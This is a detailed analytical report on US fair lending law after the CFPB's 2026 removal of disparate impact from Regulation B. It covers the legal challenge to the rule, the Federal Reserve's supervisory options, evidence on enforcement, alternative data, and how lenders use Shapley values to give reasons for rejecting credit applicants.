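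The opponents' historical argument is stronger. Congressional committees cited *Griggs*, the Board wrote the test into its rule within a year, and Congress later amended ECOA several times without removing it. The CFPB replies that this history would count for more if the statute were ambiguous, and that no court has specifically held that ECOA covers disparate impact. The second point matters because the Court in *Inclusive Communities* relied partly on the fact that the federal appeals courts agreed on the Fair Housing Act's meaning when Congress amended it.

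The CFPB fears that, to avoid liability under the effects test, lenders will consider race when they design policies and will give up cheaper or better methods whose effects they can't predict. Opponents of the repeal consider the test more important now that lenders use complex AI, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither settles what Congress meant. The CFPB's reading of ECOA is defensible, but its claim that the text is plain enough to interpret without legislative history is hard to reconcile with the Fair Housing Act's lending section.

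### The lawsuit

On May 27, 2026, four plaintiffs sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. They are the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy, and two fair lending compliance firms, BLDS and SolasAI, according to Relman Colfax (2026), a law firm representing them. They argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it. They also challenge the procedure, including the cost-benefit analysis, the 32-day comment period and the failure to convene a panel on small businesses.

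The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. In late August, Consumer Finance Monitor described the rule as in force and under challenge.

The court does not have to accept the CFPB's reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous statutes, so judges must now find the best reading themselves. The Board's 1977 rule gets no deference either, but the Supreme Court added that an interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and kept to it. The 1977 rule fits that description much better than the 2026 rule.

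If a court strikes down the rule for procedural reasons alone, the CFPB could adopt it again with better procedures. Even a ruling that ECOA covers disparate impact would not require the CFPB to look for it in examinations.

### What the Fed has done

By late August 2026, no report had appeared of the Fed announcing a change to match those of the other agencies. Ncontracts (2026), a compliance software company, wrote that every prudential regulator except the Fed had changed its approach to fair lending examinations. That may be accurate as a count of public announcements, but it does not establish that Fed examiners still test for disparate impact, or that they did so regularly before.

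On November 18, 2025, the Federal Reserve Board released operating principles for supervision that direct examiners toward material financial risks. Eight days later, in CA 25-1, its only public consumer affairs letter of the year, the Federal Reserve (2025) told Reserve Banks that the principles do not apply to consumer affairs supervision, which includes fair lending. This kept fair lending examinations outside a policy that might have narrowed them. But the Fed did not mention disparate impact in the letter, and it promised to communicate any changes through "established internal and external channels", so examiners could receive instructions that never become public.

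According to Cooley, Fed staff recommended tailored risk assessments, recurring training and close monitoring of discretionary lending at a webinar for lenders on December 16, 2025. This advice mostly concerns decisions by loan officers. It does not show whether the Fed has dropped disparate impact or kept it as a minor part of its examinations.

The Fed did withdraw a different fair lending policy. In 2022, it had joined seven other agencies in a statement encouraging special purpose credit programs, which can reserve loans for disadvantaged groups. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Jointly Rescind 2022 Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) reports that the Fed withdrew its letter on these programs, CA 22-2, on August 21, 2026. The other seven agencies jointly rescinded the statement four days later.

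The Fed may have acted alone to avoid endorsing the joint notice, in which the other agencies declared that their earlier position "cannot be reconciled" with ECOA or the Fair Housing Act. It may also have had an administrative reason. Either way, these programs are an exception to the ban on disparate treatment, so withdrawing support for them does not reveal the Fed's view of disparate impact. The Fed withdrew that support through a comment on the letter's web page, which shows how quietly it can change a fair lending policy.

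### What the Fed may still do under ECOA

The Fed cannot restore the effects test by rule for the banks it examines, because Dodd-Frank gave that power to the CFPB. ECOA also requires courts to defer to the CFPB's interpretations as if no other agency administered the law. Before *Loper Bright*, this clause would have given the CFPB a large advantage in any disagreement with the Fed. Courts now give agency interpretations little deference, and the Fed could in principle argue that the statute still covers disparate impact.

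A lender would have a strong defense, though. ECOA protects anyone who acts in good faith "in conformity with" a CFPB rule, even if a court later invalidates that rule. If a court decided in 2028 that ECOA had covered disparate impact all along, a bank that had used a card model with a large racial gap since August 2026 would argue that Regulation B had allowed it. The Fed could reply that the rule describes what ECOA prohibits and did not require the bank to use that model, but few examiners would want to cite a violation on that basis.

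A Fed examiner can still treat a large gap in approvals as a reason to look for disparate treatment, for example by asking why the bank kept an input that adds almost no accuracy. But if the bank has a plausible answer and there is no sign of intent, the ECOA inquiry probably ends there without a cited violation.

The Board still controls one version of Regulation B, part 202, which covers certain motor vehicle dealers. Its text put the effects test in a footnote, which the CFPB had no power to delete. When commenters asked the CFPB to coordinate with the Board on the dealer rule, it answered that it was available for consultation. Unless the Board has since amended part 202, two federal rules under the same statute contradict each other on the effects test.

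The contradiction has little practical effect. Part 202 does not govern the state member banks that buy dealers' loans, and the FTC, which enforces ECOA against dealers, has stopped pursuing disparate impact. The footnote could reflect the Board's considered view, but it could just as easily be old text that the Board has not yet updated.

### One bank, two models

In a hypothetical case, a state member bank with $5 billion in assets uses Model A, which has an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, for both credit cards and mortgages. The bank knows that Model B would raise the ratio to 0.81 with almost the same accuracy. The Fed examines both products.

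For credit cards, only ECOA applies, and under the current Regulation B the bank can keep Model A unless it intended to disadvantage Black applicants. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act also applies. Under *Inclusive Communities*, the bank's refusal to adopt Model B could support a disparate impact claim. The Court also required proof that a specific policy caused the disparity, so an examiner would have to show that the model caused it and could not rely on the 0.70 alone.

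In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. NCLC notes that the repeal would not eliminate disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. These claims cover home equity lines and home improvement loans as well as ordinary mortgages. They do not cover discrimination based on age, marital status or public assistance, so neither federal rule now provides a disparate impact remedy if a mortgage model unintentionally disadvantages older applicants.

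The CFPB's new ECOA commentary forbids proxies intended to advantage a group as well as those intended to disadvantage one, which gives mortgage lenders a new reason to avoid searching for alternative models. A cautious lawyer might worry that choosing Model B because it approves more Black applicants violates ECOA, while rejecting it violates the Fair Housing Act. This worry seems overstated, since a model with a smaller gap need not contain any proxy for race.

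CFPB examiners who notice a possible Fair Housing Act violation at a larger bank must consult headquarters about referring it, including to the bank's main regulator where appropriate. So the Fed could receive mortgage cases, though probably few, from an agency that no longer looks for disparate impact itself.

State law can restore the disparate impact claim for credit cards. A state regulator supervises each state member bank alongside the Fed. WBK's *NY Issues Industry Letter on Fair Lending Laws* reports that on the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded the institutions it supervises that state law still prohibits disparate impact. Massachusetts has also pursued the issue, in its settlement with the student lender Earnest. The bank's card model could therefore be lawful under ECOA and still violate the law of the state that chartered the bank.

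### Whether unfairness law could replace the test

The Fed also enforces the federal ban on unfair practices at state member banks. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. At first sight, a credit model could meet this test because refusal of credit can be a serious injury, applicants cannot see or change the model, and the benefits of keeping it look small if an alternative is almost as accurate.

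But the unfairness test counts injuries to all consumers, regardless of group. Suppose the bank has 5,000 white applicants and 1,000 Black applicants for its card. If it switched to Model B, it would approve 50 more Black applicants and 100 fewer white applicants, a net loss of 50 approvals. A disparate impact analysis would favor Model B because it narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy, while an unfairness analysis that simply added up approvals would favor Model A.

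An agency could argue that discrimination is itself an injury that deserves extra weight. The CFPB tried something similar in 2022, when it told examiners to treat discrimination as a potentially unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas struck down that policy in 2023. The ruling concerned the CFPB's powers and does not bind the Fed, but a bank could readily cite it if the Fed tried the same approach. Executive Order 14281 also applies here, since it directs agencies that enforce unfairness laws to review pending cases based on disparate impact. Unfairness law may still work against a model that is inaccurate or deceptive, but it is a poor substitute for the effects test.

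### Evidence on weaker enforcement

*Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang 2026), a staff working paper the Board published in February 2026, offers some evidence on what enforcement achieves. It studies 39 mortgage discrimination lawsuits, and the federal government brought 28 of them. Suher works at the Board, and Maury and Zhang are at law schools. The paper does not represent the Board's position.

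They compared how lenders treated applicants before and after being sued with how competitors treated applicants in the same places over the same period. If a sued bank's denial rate for Black applicants falls by 5 percentage points while its competitors' rate falls by 1 point, this method attributes 4 points to the suit. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to all lenders, such as a fall in interest rates.

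Before litigation, the sued banks denied Black applicants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than other banks did. Afterward, they cut their denial rate for Black applicants by nearly 4 points, about a third of the earlier gap in denial rates between their Black and white applicants, and the reduction lasted at least four years. Competitors in the same metropolitan area also lowered their denial rates for Black applicants, by 1 point. Loan sales to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have strict standards, gave Maury and colleagues circumstantial evidence that the additional borrowers were creditworthy.

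The competitors' response is the most relevant finding for supervision because it suggests that lenders react to the risk of enforcement, not only to a court order. Lenders won't necessarily relax when that risk falls, since a bank that has rewritten its policies and trained its staff may keep those changes. A 2023 study by Ballew and Pears, which Maury and colleagues describe, examines falling enforcement more directly. After federal fair lending actions fell by 99 percent in 2017, banks charged Black and Hispanic borrowers larger interest rate markups, especially banks that had faced enforcement before.

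Neither result isolates disparate impact or covers machine-learning models. Eighteen of the 39 lawsuits alleged discriminatory pricing and 13 alleged redlining. Complaints about pricing and loan approval often blamed loan officers' discretion, and settlements often required uniform, objective criteria. A lender that lets a model make every decision already has such criteria. The lawsuits may have worked by pushing banks to adopt them. If so, the lawsuits are a poor guide to what happens when regulators stop testing the models themselves.

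## Alternative data and the reasons given to rejected applicants

Regulation B no longer contains the effects test, but it still limits what information a credit model may use and requires a bank to tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. Both rules apply even if nobody intended the model to discriminate.

### The 2019 statement on alternative data

Alternative data means information that lenders don't usually find in credit reports or ask for in applications, such as bank-account cash flow (the money entering and leaving an account), rent payments or education. The Fed, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC encouraged responsible use of such data in the *Interagency Statement on the Use of Alternative Data in Credit Underwriting* (2019). They were most favorable toward cash-flow data. They reasoned that lenders already look at income and expenses, that bank records are reliable and specific to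 the borrower, that borrowers can choose whether to share them, and that lenders can generally explain how they used them. The agencies thought cash-flow data might particularly help people with steady income from several sources.

They wrote that data directly related to a person's finances may carry lower risks than other data, and that riskier data need more testing and stronger controls. They did not ban any kind of data or identify any as risky.

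They also described "Second Look" programs, in which a lender uses alternative data only for applicants it would otherwise refuse. A second look can't turn an approval into a refusal, but its effect on the gap in approval rates between groups depends on whom it helps. Model A approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If the second look approves a quarter of the refused applicants in each group, the ratio rises to 0.81. If it approves 40 percent of the refused white applicants but only 15 percent of the refused Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.67.

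The statement appears to remain in force. The Fed sent it to examiners with letter CA 19-11 (2019), which covers every institution the Fed supervises. In February 2026, the Fed's list of 2019 letters still included CA 19-11, with no note of withdrawal. One footnote still cites the old model risk guidance.

Cash-flow data can still cause fair lending problems. A bank statement may show public assistance payments or spending on child care. According to the CFPB's July 2026 examination manual, a lender generally may not, under Regulation B, count public assistance against an applicant, use child-rearing information to predict an interruption in income, or discount part-time income. A model that learned to penalize several small paychecks could discount part-time income without anyone intending it.

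### Education data

Information about an applicant's college is less directly related to their finances. Lenders use it because recent graduates often have short credit histories, and their education may help predict their earnings.

The CFPB was initially open to the use of alternative data. In 2017 it gave a no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considered education and employment. The letter meant that CFPB staff did not intend to take action under ECOA against Upstart over the model, though it did not establish that the model was lawful. In 2019 the CFPB published Upstart's own comparison of its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, with average interest rates 16 percent lower. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the platform by changing only the college on a hypothetical application.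 It reported in 2020 that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than an otherwise identical New York University graduate.

These results are compatible because a model can lower the average borrower's costs and still produce different prices for two people with the same finances based on where they studied. The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter in 2020 and ended it in 2022 at Upstart's request. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its general policy on such letters.

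Massachusetts was stricter with the student lender Earnest. According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. This federal figure measures the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that using it made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

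In a settlement that the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to keep the Cohort Default Rate and school rank out of its models. Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

People chose the inputs and weights for the refinancing model, which was a scorecard, so the case is not mainly evidence about machine learning. But the state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the earlier model's decisions. A model trained to replicate past decisions can repeat any bias in them, even after the lender removes the input that caused it.

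A Cohort Default Rate differs from cash-flow data mainly in that it describes other people. A borrower can improve her own cash flow by spending less than she earns, but she can't change how her college's earlier students repaid their loans. This makes the rate harder to defend as a measure of her creditworthiness, though it may still have predictive value.

### When a model may use age

Age is a prohibited basis, but Regulation B lets some models use it directly. The scoring system must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning that the lender built it from data on past applicants and validated it with accepted statistical methods. Even then, the lender may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older). For example, if a scorecard gives its highest age score, 30 points, to people between 45 and 54, it must also give at least 30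 points to people aged 62 or older.

An examiner can easily check how a scorecard treats age because the points for age are in one place. A machine-learning model may treat age differently depending on an applicant's income or debts. An examiner could rescore the files of older applicants after changing only their ages. If a 65-year-old's score rises when the examiner changes the age to 45, the model may violate the rule against penalizing older applicants for their age, even if it treats them favorably on average.

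A lender that doesn't meet the statistical standard has a "judgmental" system and generally can't use age this way. Some banks combine a qualifying score with a judgmental system. Under the official commentary, the CFPB lets a loan officer consider cash flow alongside the score without changing the score's legal status, but the officer is still subject to the stricter limits on age.

### Whether cash-flow data widens access

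The evidence for cash-flow data is encouraging but modest. For *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), the nonprofit research center FinRegLab built credit models with and without cash-flow data and compared their predictions with how people repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model using both credit bureau and cash-flow data predicted repayment best, overall and for every subgroup. It also had the highest approval rates for most subgroups at most risk thresholds, while approving relatively few people who later defaulted.

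The machine-learning model that used only credit bureau data generally came second. Small improvements can affect many people. A 4 percent increase in the number of borrowers who qualify would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages. But FinRegLab reports that adding cash-flow data helped less than adopting machine learning did. The study was also weakest on people with little or no credit history, whom cash-flow data should help most, because it had limited data on them.

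Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference between groups in small-business lending. They used data from three financial technology companies to compare underwriting that relied heavily on personal credit scores with underwriting that also used business checking accounts. The account data improved default predictions, particularly for younger owners, and raised their approval rates relative to those of older owners. This helps people with short credit histories, but it also shows that a neutral data source can affect age groups differently.

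Federal Reserve Bank economists Julapa Jagtiani and Catharine Lemieux had earlier found that the correlation between loan grades at LendingClub, an online lender, and borrowers' credit scores fell from about 80 percent for loans made in 2007 to about 35 percent for those made in 2014 and 2015. Some borrowers with low credit scores received better grades and cheaper loans as a result. The drop shows that LendingClub was using other information, but not how much of it was about cash flow.

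This may matter less at the small banks that the Fed examines under ECOA. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), a study of small-business lending, found that small banks and other community lenders were increasingly interested in electronic cash-flow data but often lacked the staff and technology to use it.

### The adverse action notice

A bank that refuses credit must explain why, whatever data it used. It must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must notify an existing customer within 30 days of closing an account or worsening its terms. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

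The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to mention it. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. An accurate notice can therefore still leave the applicant unsure what to change.

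A separate law often requires lenders to list the factors that lowered an applicant's credit bureau score, but that list does not satisfy ECOA, because a bank using its own model may have refused the applicant for different reasons. If an application falls into a gray area after scoring and a loan officer then refuses it on a second look, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's review.

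### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons for a low score. The bank can compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, or with all applicants. Either way, the main reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that group's average.

Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a cutoff of 130 points. A rejected applicant scored 100.

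| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
| Account age | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Income | 50 | 48 | None | 48 | None |
| Total | 100 | 133 | | 118 | |

The lender can lawfully name card use as the applicant's main problem if it compares them with people near the cutoff, or account age if it compares them with all applicants.

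With three factors, the bank would probably list both problems, and the choice of comparison would change only their order. When there are hundreds of inputs and room for four reasons, that choice can determine which problems the applicant hears about.

The comparison with people near the cutoff is usually more useful to the applicant. Matching their average card use would raise this applicant's total to 125, and matching their average account age would raise it to 110. The applicant would need both improvements to pass.

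### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because each factor has its own points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Many lenders and software vendors therefore use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Applied to credit, they divide the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score among the inputs:

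$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any set of inputs that excludes *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group, called the baseline. The formula measures how much the score changes when input *i* switches to the applicant's value, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could switch.

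For example, suppose a model deducts 30 points only when an applicant has both high card use and new accounts. The applicant has both, and nobody in the baseline group has either. If card use switches from a baseline value to the applicant's value first, the score doesn't change until account age switches too, so the 30-point drop is attributed to account age. In the other order, the drop is attributed to card use. Averaging the two orders assigns 15 points to each input.

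On the three-factor scorecard, the formula simply subtracts the baseline group's average points from the applicant's points, which reproduces both of the commentary's methods. The Shapley value for card use is 20 − 45 = −25 if the baseline is people near the cutoff, and 20 − 28 = −8 if it is all applicants. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method in the commentary, so a bank that uses one of these baselines can reasonably argue that Shapley values are lawful. A different baseline, such as the bank's safest borrowers, would be harder to justify.

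Exact calculation is often impractical because 30 inputs form more than a billion groups, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### When inputs overlap

Correlated inputs create a harder problem, because the bank has to choose how to define *v*(*S*) when some inputs are missing. Suppose a model deducts 20 points for late payments and ignores overdrafts, and the rejected applicant has both. In the baseline group, half the people have both and half have neither, so the average deduction is 10 points.

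One version of the method fills in the missing inputs independently. It assigns the whole 10-point shortfall to late payments and none to overdrafts, which matches how the model works. But it also scores hypothetical people who have late payments and no overdrafts. Nobody in the data has that combination, so a complex model's scores for it may be unreliable.

The other version fills in missing inputs with values from real people who resemble the applicant. Knowing about the overdrafts is then enough to infer the late payments, so the method assigns 5 points to each. A notice based on this version could list overdrafts as a reason for refusal, which would violate the commentary's requirement that reasons relate only to factors the model actually scored.

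Overlapping inputs can also hide a principal reason. If a model has ten similar measures of card use and each lowers the applicant's score by 3 points, an account-age input that lowers it by 8 points will rank first, even though card use lowers it by 30 points in total. The bank can fix this by adding up the values for related inputs before ranking them, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together, and a broad group such as "credit history" may be too vague for the notice.

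FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source ones, on consumer credit models. The results, published in 2022, showed that some tools reliably identified inputs that drove a model's decisions, but no tool did best at every regulatory task. A bank therefore can't assume that a tool is adequate because it uses a well-known method. A bank can check the reasons in a rejection notice by changing the listed inputs to the values of applicants who were narrowly approved and seeing whether the score improves substantially. If changing inputs that the notice omitted would help much more, the bank has probably given the wrong reasons.

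Notices can also give the wrong reasons because of simpler problems. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's employees had to pick the reason for a refusal from a drop-down menu, which at times lacked educational factors that Earnest's models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. According to the state, Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but when it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant without any insight into that model. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable credit models and to check the accuracy of each reason on each notice.

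### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

The CFPB once addressed these problems in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its guidance for lenders and the agencies that enforce ECOA. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defense. The CFPB added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

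Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. The CFPB (2024) explained that a lender can't tick the closest item if the real reason isn't on the form. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a card limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice might have to name the type of shop. The shopping example is relevant to cash-flow models because bank records can show where people shop.

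The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. They are among the 67 documents listed in the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The list does not include the 2019 statement on alternative data. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it would not prioritize enforcing the guidance in the meantime. It did not criticize the reasoning of either circular.

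Lenders' legal duties changed little. The requirement to give accurate reasons never depended on the circulars, and NCLC (2025) pointed out that their withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged. The 2026 amendments concerned disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, and the CFPB kept the notice rules in its July 2026 manual. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's examples or its explicit warning about validating explanations, so a bank that sends a vague notice can now more easily argue that it complied.

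The Fed can enforce the notice rule without the circulars at the banks it examines under ECOA. An examiner who finds that a notice named a factor the model did not score can cite Regulation B without showing intent or a gap between groups. For a credit card model, this makes the notice rule easier to apply than what remains of ECOA's ban on discrimination.

The Fed has published much less than the CFPB did about explaining complex models. In the 2019 statement, it and the other agencies reminded lenders to consider the notice requirements but did not discuss explanation methods. In a January 2021 speech on AI in financial services, Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, noted that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit and that opaque models can make this difficult. She also argued that the need to understand a model depends on its use, so a bank might tolerate more opacity in a model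 used only to question another model's results than in one that triggers decisions automatically.

That is compatible with the CFPB's 2022 position, since banks most need to understand the models they use to reject applicants. But Brainard did not say that a bank must give up a model it can't explain, and her speech did not set a standard for choosing a baseline or validating Shapley values.
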